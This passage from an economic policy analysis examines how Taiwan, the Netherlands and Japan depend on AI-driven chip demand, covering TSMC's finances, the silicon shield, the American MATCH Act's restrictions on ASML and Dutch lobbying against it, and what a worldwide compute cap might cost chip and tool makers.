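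The statistics office has identified this dependence as a risk. In February it said that American cloud companies might delay or cut their capital spending. By November its concerns included wider American export controls on AI, financing costs and stricter local regulation of data centres, which many communities oppose. Tsai Yu-tai, who heads the office's statistics department, said he had included the export controls and data-centre reviews in the forecast and had therefore been cautious about exports in 2027. He expected little effect in the short term because work on many planned data centres would begin that year. He was less sure when new rules would take effect and whether companies would respond by investing less.

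Tsai's comments show that a government agency already counts AI regulation as a cost to Taiwan. He was explaining a forecast, not lobbying Washington to change anything.

Taiwan's export orders rose 78.3% from a year earlier to almost $124 billion in October 2026, and orders from the United States rose 96.3%, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren*. But Lu Cheng-tao, chief economist at President Capital Management, thought buying momentum was very likely to change in the first half of 2027. The statistics office is more confident, partly because large customers have signed multi-year supply agreements.

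### TSMC

TSMC's net profit rose 68.7% to NT$763 billion ($24 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, its sixth record quarter in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Its revenue was NT$1,494 billion, and Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) gives an operating margin of 58.7%, which implies an operating profit of about NT$877 billion.

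This is equivalent to roughly a tenth of Taiwan's GDP for the quarter, which was about NT$8.2 trillion, based on the central bank's data for the same quarter of 2025 plus the reported growth. TSMC's value added also includes wages and depreciation, so its full share of GDP is probably higher, although it earns some of its profit abroad. The company's tax bill is also large. Its net profit was NT$114 billion (about 1.4% of GDP) lower than its operating profit, and income tax accounts for most of the difference. All taxes in Taiwan together come to around 14 or 15% of GDP.

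AI's share of TSMC's revenue is harder to establish. High-performance computing accounted for 68% of revenue in the third quarter and smartphones for 21%. But high-performance computing also includes processors for ordinary computers, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC put AI accelerators alone at a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. The AI share in late 2026 is probably well above that figure and below 68%.

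A fall in orders would reduce profit by a larger percentage than revenue, because a chip factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. If TSMC's third-quarter revenue had been 30% lower and its costs unchanged, its operating profit would have fallen by about half. In practice the fall would have been somewhat smaller, because TSMC would have spent less on materials and power.

TSMC is also adding to its fixed costs, with plans to spend $60–64 billion on new plants and equipment in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the October 2026 earnings call that it would build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. One of them, a factory in Tainan for three-nanometre chips, should start production in the first half of 2028. A compute cap that began in 2027 could leave that factory with too few orders. A production quota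 would also make some of the new plants unnecessary, though higher chip prices would offset part of the loss.

Many people in Taiwan have money in TSMC. The company makes up around two-fifths of the value of the Taipei stock market, and the government's National Development Fund owns about 6% of it. TSMC paid NT$467 billion in dividends in 2025, or NT$18 a share, and promised at least NT$23 a share for 2026 (TSMC, 2026). Most of the dividends go to foreign investors, who own most of the shares. But in August 2026 the statistics office raised its forecast for household spending, partly because share prices had made people richer (Focus Taiwan).

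TSMC's growth also strains Taiwan's electricity supply. The rating agency S&P Global estimated that the company used about 8% of the island's electricity in 2023 and could use 24% by 2030. A compute cap that slowed TSMC's expansion would leave more power for other users, which is one of the few direct benefits Taiwan would get from a cap.

### Foxconn and the server makers

Taiwan is also home to Foxconn (formally Hon Hai), the world's largest server assembler, and to its rivals Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn. Foxconn grew by assembling iPhones, but in 2025 its cloud and networking business overtook consumer electronics as its largest source of revenue.

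Server makers add more to Taiwan's exports than to its income. An assembler buys expensive accelerators and memory, puts them into a rack and sells the rack for slightly more than the parts cost. Foxconn's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is around 6%, compared with 66.4% at TSMC. Assemblers employ many people, and their thin margins give them little protection if a limit on compute cuts orders.

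Server makers can move production more easily than TSMC can, and already have plants in Mexico, the United States and South-East Asia. That would help them under a limit on one country's data centres, but not under a worldwide cap.

### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese see the chip industry as protection against China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" for this idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. A war could destroy Taiwan's factories or cut off their power, materials and foreign technicians, and China would then lose chips its own industries need. The United States and its allies would lose even more, so Beijing has to expect that they would help defend Taiwan.

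If the argument is right, a compute cap might threaten Taiwan's security as well as its income, because fewer American companies would depend on Taiwan for AI chips. But the effect depends on what else TSMC makes. AI chips used only a small part of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, so makers of phones, computers and network equipment would still need Taiwan under a strict cap. AI has grown since then, but TSMC would still be hard to replace.

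If US leaders think AI will decide which country is stronger, they have a reason to fight for Taiwan to keep access to its chip factories. A treaty that slowed AI everywhere could weaken that reason. It could also make China less anxious that Taiwan's chips are giving the United States a decisive lead, which would reduce one motive for an attack.

A limit on supply, such as a production quota, would make each remaining factory more important to its customers. International inspectors in TSMC's plants might add to the protection this gives Taiwan, since an attack would endanger foreign officials. However, China might object to any treaty that treated Taiwan's authorities as a party.

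Sceptics doubt that the shield exists. China's claim to Taiwan is about sovereignty and national history, and a government willing to accept a war with the United States might accept a chip shortage too. Taiwan also avoided invasion for decades before it led the world in advanced chips, so other things must have deterred China for much of that time, including the difficulty of crossing the strait and the possibility of American intervention.

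Export controls also weaken the shield, because if China cannot buy TSMC's best AI chips, it has less to lose if the factories that make them are destroyed. It might even gain, because a war would deprive its rivals of the chips. American politicians who worry about depending on Taiwan have tried to move production to the United States, which over time gives them less reason to defend the island.

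The last objection seems the most important for compute limits. A cap would reduce how many chips the world buys from Taiwan, but the world would still have to buy most of them there. A new factory in Arizona, by contrast, gives American customers an alternative. If Taipei wants to preserve the shield, it has more to fear from production moving abroad than from selling fewer chips.

### What Taipei has accepted and resisted

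Taiwan's government has imposed destination controls of its own. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, the two companies at the centre of China's effort to make advanced chips, to its list of entities that Taiwanese firms need a permit to sell strategic goods to. The decision came after a TSMC-made chip was found in one of Huawei's AI processors. The chip had apparently reached Huawei through an intermediary.

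The listing had little effect on TSMC, because American rules had already stopped it from supplying Huawei in 2020. It affected Taiwanese suppliers of materials, equipment and construction services more. Taipei was willing to put security ahead of some of its exporters' sales, which suggests that chip-producing governments do not oppose every limit. But this limit applied to a hostile neighbour and did not affect sales to American customers.

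Taipei also restricts where its companies may use their newest technology. For years officials required chipmakers to keep plants abroad at least one generation behind those at home. In late 2025 they described a stricter two-generation rule, known as N-2. The rule protects jobs and the silicon shield but does not limit how many chips TSMC may make.

How much the rule restricts TSMC depends on how officials count generations. The company earned 8% of its wafer revenue from two-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2026. Its second Arizona factory, which will make three-nanometre chips, should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. That would put Arizona one full generation behind Taiwan, or two if officials count the improved version of the two-nanometre process separately.

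In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, proposed that the United States make at home half of the chips it needs from Taiwan. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her negotiators had not discussed a 50-50 split and would not agree to one.

Taiwan and the United States announced a trade deal in January 2026. The United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees for smaller suppliers. A company building a chip plant in the United States could import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of any new chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity after completion.

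A company planning an American plant that can process 20,000 wafers a month could import chips from another 50,000 wafers a month without the extra tariff during construction, and from 30,000 a month afterwards. The arrangement rewards companies for moving production but does not limit the world's total chip supply.

Cheng soon rejected a further American demand, Lutnick's proposal to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. She called it impossible because Taiwan had built its network of suppliers over decades. Taiwan was more willing to pay for access to the American market than to give up its central position in chip production.

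In February 2026 the statistics office attributed part of its higher growth forecast to the end of uncertainty over tariffs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's GDP growth forecast raised to 7.71% for 2026* (2026). The uncertainty had returned by November, when the office listed a new American trade investigation and possible changes to the agreement among its main risks. Taiwan is not a party to the multilateral declarations on chip supply chains, so it has to settle most of these questions bilaterally with Washington.

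TSMC's interests do not always match those of Taiwan's government. The company can serve American customers from Arizona as well as from Tainan, and Wei said in October that it was considering Texas for further expansion. In May 2025 TSMC asked the US Department of Commerce not to put tariffs on chips, which would raise their price, arguing that weaker demand could delay its Arizona plants. A compute cap would also weaken demand, so TSMC could make a similar argument against one, though its submission concerned only tariffs.

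### Those who gain little

Household spending grew only 1.46% in 2025, while the economy grew 8.68%. Taiwan's central bank partly blamed the dispute over American tariffs, which made people cautious. AmCham Taiwan's *Macroeconomic Brief* (2025) found domestic demand weak outside the high-tech sector. Electronics and communications goods made up 74% of exports that year, up from 44.8% in 2017. Makers of more traditional products struggled to compete with cheap goods from China's surplus factories.

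The boom has since spread further. The statistics office expects household spending to grow by 4.74% in 2026. Economists disagree about how much other manufacturers have gained. TIER still described demand outside AI as weak in November. But the bank Standard Chartered saw a recovery in traditional industries, with double-digit growth in exports of metals, minerals and plastics, according to UA.News' *Standard Chartered raises Taiwan GDP forecast to 12.8%*. Both can be right if these industries are growing again after several bad years.

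People who rent their homes and own no shares benefit less from the boom. Tsai expects rents and restaurant prices to keep rising because the economy is strong and companies are raising wages. The Taiwan Research Institute (2026) thinks high house prices and unequal incomes are holding back consumption. Some renters might be better off with a slower boom, provided they kept their jobs and still got pay rises.

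The government is trying to share the gains. It paid every resident NT$10,000 (about $315) in late 2025, and another payment of the same size should add about 0.35 percentage points to growth in 2027. If voters come to expect such payments, more of them will have reason to worry about threats to chip exports. Local politicians also want part of the industry. In October 2026 the candidates for mayor of Kaohsiung, a southern port city, presented plans for developing AI businesses.

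Others see the dependence as a danger. Focus Taiwan's *Economists see AI boom sustaining Taiwan growth, urge diversification* (2026) reports that economists at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank urged Taiwan to use the boom to diversify. A more varied economy would lose less from a limit on compute, but diversifying would take years.

Chip workers are much less organised in Taiwan than in South Korea. TSMC has no union nearly as powerful as Samsung's, and its founder, Morris Chang, long opposed unions. The company instead shares profits on terms it sets itself. Its board approved about NT$140 billion in bonuses and profit-sharing for 2024, so employees gain from AI demand without having to bargain. Taiwanese law also makes strikes difficult. A union must first go through mediation and then win the votes of more than half of all its members in a secret ballot.

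TSMC's engineers would lose money under a compute cap, much as Samsung's memory workers would, but the engineers would have to rely on their managers to speak for them. Labour groups elsewhere in Taiwan have other priorities, and in October 2026 they were asking the government to make employers pay more into workers' pensions.

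## The Netherlands: ASML and the fight over the MATCH Act

The Netherlands is the clearest documented case of a chip-producing country lobbying against a limit. In 2026 Dutch ministers went to Washington to argue against the MATCH Act, an American bill that would restrict which machines ASML can sell and service in China. The Dutch government had accepted several earlier restrictions on the company, so the dispute helps show which limits a producing country will accept and which it will oppose.

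### Controls the Dutch accepted

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed one sale in 2018 but let the licence lapse in 2019. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes heavy American pressure behind that decision. Washington could not block the sale directly, because its rules covered a foreign product only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and this machine was below that threshold. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead took the matter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the Act.

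Chinese chipmakers then bought DUV machines. In 2023 the Dutch government began to require export licences for ASML's better DUV models, the NXT:2000 series and above, but not for older ones. That October the United States, acting alone, restricted two of the older models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the ground that they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments at once.

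In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those two models from the United States and copied the American wording into its own rules. This changed who issued the licences more than it changed which machines needed them. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted for the country's security, because technical progress had made these exports riskier. The Croatian outlet tportal, relaying Reuters, expected the step to ease tension between the Dutch and American governments.

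The United States also exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, when it extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024. ASML could still maintain machines in Chinese factories, including models it could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers cannot do such work at China's advanced chip plants.

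These controls did not cost ASML much at first. Chinese companies bought about 15% of its equipment in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. In 2025 Chinese demand for DUV machines was again stronger than ASML had expected. Customers who fear a ban buy early, so a control that spares older machines can raise sales for several years. The Dutch government's consent to controls up to 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a large loss.

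### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House on 2 April 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and four senators introduced a companion bill on 13 April. The House bill contains two overlapping restrictions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

One provision of the MATCH Act covers machines that no Chinese company makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's, regardless of who in China is buying. The bill as introduced names several types, including every immersion DUV machine. These are the most capable DUV machines, and they print through a thin layer of water to get finer patterns. Until now the Dutch have judged DUV exports model by model and case by case.

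The other restriction, on customers, would bar nearly all equipment containing American technology from factories connected with five Chinese companies: Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. It would also cover other Chinese plants that make advanced chips. Suppliers could not service machines at any of these sites, and servicing, as the bill defines it, includes installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. Chip plants in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt.

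The timetable in the House version as introduced runs as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the law taking effect, American officials list the machines and factories it covers. They start talks with allied supplier countries, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, at once.
2. After 150 days they either certify that all these countries have adopted equivalent controls or name the ones that have not.
3. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps that Washington can verify.
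4. For each country that has not aligned, the United States claims jurisdiction over the equipment and applies its own controls. It can do so directly or by restricting the American components inside the machines.
5. If the country later adopts matching rules, officials may lift the American ones.

The bill would remove the obstacle that Washington faced in 2019 by letting American controls apply to a machine with any American content, or one containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. That would cover almost every advanced chipmaking tool.

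The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) puts more weight on positive incentives for allies. Before imposing controls on an ally's companies, officials would also have to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially undermine American security. ChinaTalk considers the two versions identical in substance, but the certification could give an administration some room to avoid a confrontation.

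The sponsors made concessions in a revised draft of 16 April. It dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes in memory chips, and softened the rule on servicing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The American company Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominate cryogenic etching. The draft kept the ban on immersion lithography machines, which only ASML and Nikon sell in volume. Congress seems to have given way more readily where an American company had sales to lose, although existing American rules already restricted cryogenic etching tools for advanced Chinese plants.

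The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the Act to the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman they needed, had given his approval. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the agreed version again softens the servicing clause, requiring companies to get American permission to service restricted machines rather than banning the work outright.

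### The sponsors' case

The sponsors say that American companies have been hurt by controls that their foreign competitors can sidestep. Senator Pete Ricketts said the current arrangement "puts American companies last" (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). An investigation led by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $26.2 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned enterprises in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022. These totals include sales by American suppliers, so they do not show how much business Dutch and Japanese suppliers took from American companies.

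The security argument is based on China's use of DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors. More than 300 of the machines now run in Chinese factories. Chinese engineers make the advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times. According to industry insiders cited in the Hindustan Times, about 40% of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. Moolenaar also told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market.

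Restricting maintenance would probably slow China sooner than a ban on new machines. CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV equipment for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but without ASML's help the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff inside Chinese plants to calibrate machines and swap parts, and some experts told ChinaTalk that without them the equipment could stop working within a year.

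ChinaTalk itself doubts that the plants would stop production. Most of the engineers are Chinese and would stay in the country, where the chipmakers could hire them at higher pay. Spare parts would be harder to secure, but Beijing RSLaser might supply replacement light sources, and unauthorised parts are already actively traded. The Economist quotes the pseudonymous lithography specialist Lithos Graphein, who thinks a Chinese company called Shanghai Aishengna could recruit ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. The Act could therefore disrupt Chinese production for a year or two and leave ASML with a stronger competitor later.

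The restriction would affect much more than AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it would need DUV machines to make more of them. Chinese memory makers would also find it harder to expand, which would keep memory scarce. Samsung and SK hynix might therefore gain from the same law that hurts ASML, provided their own factories in China stay exempt.

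### China's share of ASML's sales

Press reports give different figures for ASML's dependence on China, partly because they mix net system sales, which cover machines, with total net sales, which also include maintenance and upgrades.

| Period | China's share | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 33% | Net system sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Total net sales |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% | Net system sales |
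| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | Net system sales |
| 2026, company forecast | About 20% | Total net sales |

The market researcher TrendForce took the 33% and 36% figures from ASML's results presentation. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives the share of total sales in 2025, and The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* gives the share for the first quarter of 2026. Caixin Global (2026) compares 33% for 2025 with 20% for 2026, which makes the decline look steeper than it is. As a share of total sales, the decline is from 29.1% to about 20%.

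ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, so China accounted for about €9.5 billion. Maintenance and upgrades worldwide brought in €8.2 billion, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, which leaves roughly €24.5 billion for machines. China's share of that, a third, is €8.1 billion. The remaining €1.4 billion or so from China should be what customers there paid for maintenance and upgrades, a little over 4% of ASML's total sales. That is close to what IO+ calls the usual estimate, $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

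ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has given a much larger figure, warning that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. Based on 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, which is more than three times what China seems to have paid for servicing and nearly three quarters of all the Chinese business ASML expects in 2026. The estimate makes more sense if it includes lost sales of new machines, either because the Act would ban those sales or because customers would not buy the machines without a promise of maintenance.

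ASML's losses now depend heavily on how the United States handles requests for permission to service machines. If it approves most of them, ASML will mainly lose new sales, but if it refuses them, the softer wording will make little difference.

If ASML lost sales in China, its profit would fall faster than its revenue, as at TSMC. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, and it would still need most of that work to stay ahead. Critics of the Act conclude that losing Chinese revenue could weaken the Western toolmakers its sponsors want to protect. The argument is sound in principle, but ASML also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, and could cut those payments before it cut research.

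### The Eindhoven region

ASML's headquarters are in Veldhoven, on the edge of Eindhoven, and the region has planned much of its growth around the company. In March 2024, after ASML raised doubts about expanding in the Netherlands, the Dutch government announced a €2.5 billion programme for housing, transport, education and electricity connections in the region. If ASML's orders fell for a long time, the region would not have all the jobs that this public investment was meant to serve.

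ASML had 5,100 suppliers worldwide in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Their interests differ somewhat from ASML's. Only 48 of the 535 machines ASML sold that year were EUV machines, but they brought in 48% of system sales. China buys the cheaper DUV machines. If AI orders for EUV replaced the Chinese business euro for euro, ASML would earn the same revenue from fewer machines, but suppliers of DUV parts could lose work.

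Jobs at ASML do not follow its orders closely, though employees have a stake in its sales. In January 2026, amid record AI demand, the company reported €13.2 billion of new orders for a single quarter and announced that it would cut about 1,700 jobs, 4% of its workforce, mostly in management and IT.

### From The Hague to Washington and Beijing

The Dutch government opposed the bill by May 2026, as IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) reported. On 15 June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he shared his partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. He wanted officials to assess each licence application separately rather than adopt a general policy of refusal for certain countries.

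Eight days later Sjoerdsma was in Washington to see Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. He called it "exceptional" for a Dutch minister to take such concerns to Congress and said the stakes for his country might be very high. The government planned further meetings on the issue, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten also raised it in Washington. The government is openly lobbying for a position that ASML, the country's largest technology company, shares.

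In November the foreign ministry called the Act's extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch government was focused on making sure the Act did not pass. The Netherlands and China agreed to continue their talks on export controls and to stay in contact about semiconductors. Their joint declaration did not mention the Act, and Berendsen also complained about China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, so the visit does not suggest that the Netherlands had sided with China against the United States.

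The Dutch also have reason to worry about Chinese retaliation. In April China adopted rules that let it fine foreign companies, freeze their assets and restrict their trade if they help carry out foreign laws that Beijing considers improper. ASML might then have to break Chinese rules to obey American ones. China had already retaliated in 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. It stopped exports from the company's Chinese plants, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips.

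Dutch officials have also prepared for the Act to pass. Sjoerdsma said the government would then ask the American administration not to enforce it, according to the Amuse on X newsletter. Jetten planned to speak to President Trump about the Act at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The administration may be more open to a deal than Congress, since the White House reportedly asked for the Act to cover only equipment for advanced chips.

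The European Commission has joined the Dutch in urging Congress to drop the bill. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal in the European Parliament, and Bernd Lange, the German social democrat who chairs its trade committee, have argued that the Act could weaken European trust in American technology policy. They and other critics point out that Nvidia could still sell some advanced chips to China while Washington demanded that ASML stop selling older machines there.

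The EU could go beyond statements by using its anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023. The law covers cases in which a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to push a member state into a policy decision. A 150-day ultimatum to adopt American-style controls fits that description fairly well. But a qualified majority of EU governments would have to agree that coercion had taken place before the Commission could retaliate, for example by limiting American companies' access to public contracts.

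An older European law forbids companies in the EU to obey foreign laws that the EU puts on a list. Adding the MATCH Act to that list might be worse for ASML than doing nothing. ASML would face European penalties for obeying the act and American penalties for disobeying it, and it depends on American technology, including light sources from its own subsidiary Cymer in California. Europe could also threaten to withhold ASML's machines from American chip plants, but carrying out that threat would deprive ASML of some of its best customers.

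### Lobbying results

Toolmakers and their governments have won small changes at most. On 16 October the chip-equipment association SEMI and two American business groups asked Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments, warning that technical definitions in a law would quickly become outdated. The Act went into the defence package anyway. ASML and The Hague wanted the softer rule on servicing, but the sponsors had already moved towards it in April, two months before Sjoerdsma's visit. His lobbying may only have helped to keep that concession.

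Nvidia, an American company with the White House on its side, did better in 2025, when it persuaded Congress to remove a different chip bill from the defence package.

### Sovereignty and sales

The Dutch government opposes the Act, arguing that each country should set its own export rules. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," Sjoerdsma said. The government also says the Act would harm ASML and the Dutch economy and speed up China's search for alternatives.

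The government's past behaviour suggests that it is sincere about the sovereignty argument. In 2024 it adopted American restrictions almost word for word and in return regained the power to issue the licences. Sjoerdsma has said that the Netherlands wants to keep sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but wants to do so voluntarily. Many Dutch people who have never thought about lithography can also resent another country deciding what a Dutch company may repair.

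Yet the principle would not stop the Netherlands from adopting the American rules voluntarily, as it did in 2024. The government has argued for case-by-case licensing, which would preserve more of ASML's sales. It presumably cares about both principle and money. The 2024 decision came when Chinese purchases were near their peak and complying cost little. A better test of the government's commitment to the principle would be whether it accepted a large loss of sales under its own rules.

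A compute treaty that the Netherlands had negotiated and ratified would mostly remove the sovereignty objection, because Washington would not have imposed it. The commercial objection would remain and would probably be stronger, because a worldwide limit would affect customers who matter far more to ASML than China does.

### AI orders and a worldwide cap

AI has made ASML less vulnerable to losing Chinese business. At the end of 2025, the company had a backlog of €38.8 billion in machine orders not yet recorded as sales. Memory makers accounted for 40% of the backlog. China's share was about 20%, which left around €31 billion in orders from other countries, more than three times ASML's total sales to China in 2025.

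Dassen's estimate can be used to calculate how much growth would offset the Act. If China provides 20% of sales and the Act removes revenue equal to 14.5% of the total, sales to the rest of the world would have to grow by about 18% to replace it. ASML's total sales grew by 15.6% in 2025, so replacing the lost revenue might take little more than a year while the boom lasts. If AI orders had been weak, the same law could have caused a long decline.

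Memory makers that lost their Chinese HBM customers could sell the same product to others, but ASML would be replacing its lost Chinese sales with sales of a different product. Chinese plants that make ordinary chips buy DUV machines, whereas AI has increased demand most for EUV machines. ASML said its mainstream business outside China remained weak in 2025, so it might struggle to find new buyers for some of the DUV machines, though its profits could recover even if those machines stayed unsold.

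A worldwide cap on compute use would remove much of this protection. South Korea bought 25% of ASML's machines by value in 2025, Taiwan 22% and the United States 12%, according to the investment research firm Zacks. Dassen attributes growth in that business largely to AI, in advanced processors and in memory. If a cap led customers to cancel half of the non-Chinese backlog, ASML would lose about €15.5 billion of orders. That is more than three times the annual revenue that Dassen fears losing under the MATCH Act, but the comparison is loose because ASML would have recorded those sales over more than one year.

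Not all those orders depend on AI. Phone and computer makers also need advanced chips, so a chipmaker might keep a machine on order to supply them.

Maintenance would also reduce ASML's losses under a cap, because existing factories would keep running and still need its engineers and spare parts. Service and upgrade sales grew by 26.2% in 2025, partly because some customers were using their machines more intensively. This income would therefore shrink if plants ran below capacity, but it would still be much steadier than sales of new machines. The MATCH Act threatens maintenance in China as well as new sales there, which is one reason ASML objects to a law that affects only about a fifth of its business.

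A compute cap that applied only to the United States and its allies would make China more valuable to ASML, because Chinese chipmakers could keep expanding while its other customers stopped. The Dutch would then have a stronger reason to resist export controls. The Netherlands could more easily combine a cap with restrictions on China if China had accepted the same cap.

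## Japan: chip equipment, alignment with Washington and Chinese retaliation

Under the MATCH Act, Japan, like the Netherlands, would have to adopt American rules on chipmaking equipment or have Washington impose them. Japan has more companies at risk than the Netherlands, but its economy depends less on any one of them. China has also been restricting trade with Japan in 2026, mostly because of a dispute over Taiwan.

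### Tools, materials and memory

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, sells coaters and etching machines, which cut the circuit pattern into the layer beneath the resist after exposure. In the year to March 2025, the company's sales to DRAM makers rose 59%, helped by HBM, and DRAM reached 31% of its sales of new machines, according to the transcript in AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

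HBM also brings business to two more specialised companies, Disco and Advantest. Disco makes machines that grind wafers thin and cut them into chips. Memory makers are moving from stacks of 8 chips to stacks of 12 and 16, so each stack needs more thinned chips. One faulty chip can ruin the whole stack, so memory makers also do a lot of testing, much of it on Advantest's machines. Advantest's sales of test systems rose 51.1% in a year to ¥723.1 billion for April to December 2025, and its profit on them doubled, according to Japan IR's *Advantest Corporation*.

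Kioxia makes NAND flash memory. Its revenue reached a record ¥543.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and the company credited AI demand, according to TrendForce's *Kioxia Posts Record ¥543.6B Q3 FY25 Revenue, Confirms 2026 NAND Fully Booked* (2026).

None of these figures isolates AI. The closest measure for Tokyo Electron is a forecast by its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, that equipment for advanced chips would reach nearly 40% of sales by fiscal 2026, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). Not all of those chips are for AI, so AI's direct share of sales is probably lower.

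Japanese companies also make most of the world's photoresist. They hold at least 60% of the market in another 70 advanced chip materials, and Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO together supply roughly 60% of silicon wafers, according to Teece and Linden's *US Allies, Partners, and Friends*. Factories use up these materials with every wafer, so materials makers, unlike toolmakers, keep their income when chip production stops growing.

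A production quota would therefore suit Japan less than South Korea. Chipmakers would earn the extra profit from restricted supply, while toolmakers would sell few machines to factories that could not expand. Materials makers would sell less and gain only if they could raise their prices. Kioxia is the main exception, since a quota on flash memory might increase its profits.

### The 2023 controls

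In March 2023 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that exporters would need licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the rule took effect that July. The list includes machines for cleaning, thin-film deposition, lithography, etching and inspection. Japan had reached an understanding with the United States and the Netherlands in January, but the governments did not publish its terms.

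METI required a licence for every destination and did not name China, saying it wanted to keep the technology out of military use. But exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Tokyo Electron can ship a listed machine to Samsung under a general licence but needs a separate decision for each sale to SMIC, so in practice the controls depend on the destination. Beijing objected to them despite the neutral wording, and Japan added more items in April 2025, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

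The American rules of October 2022 name China and restrict what American companies and citizens may do there, whereas Japan mainly controls equipment exports. This is why Tokyo Electron, like ASML, can still service machines at advanced Chinese plants but Lam Research cannot.

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to end this difference. According to ChinaTalk, servicing in China brings in up to 25% of an allied toolmaker's total income. That looks too high for Tokyo Electron, at least as a share of revenue. Its field solutions business, which includes parts, servicing, used machines and modifications, had worldwide sales of ¥538.3 billion in the year to March 2025, or 22% of the company's total.

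### Sales to China since 2023

The controls did little harm at first. Fortune (2023) reported that by December 2023 Tokyo Electron had found their effect smaller than expected, because Chinese customers were buying older kinds of equipment. China's share of the company's sales reached 50% in the second quarter of 2024 but had fallen to 27% by the first quarter of 2026.

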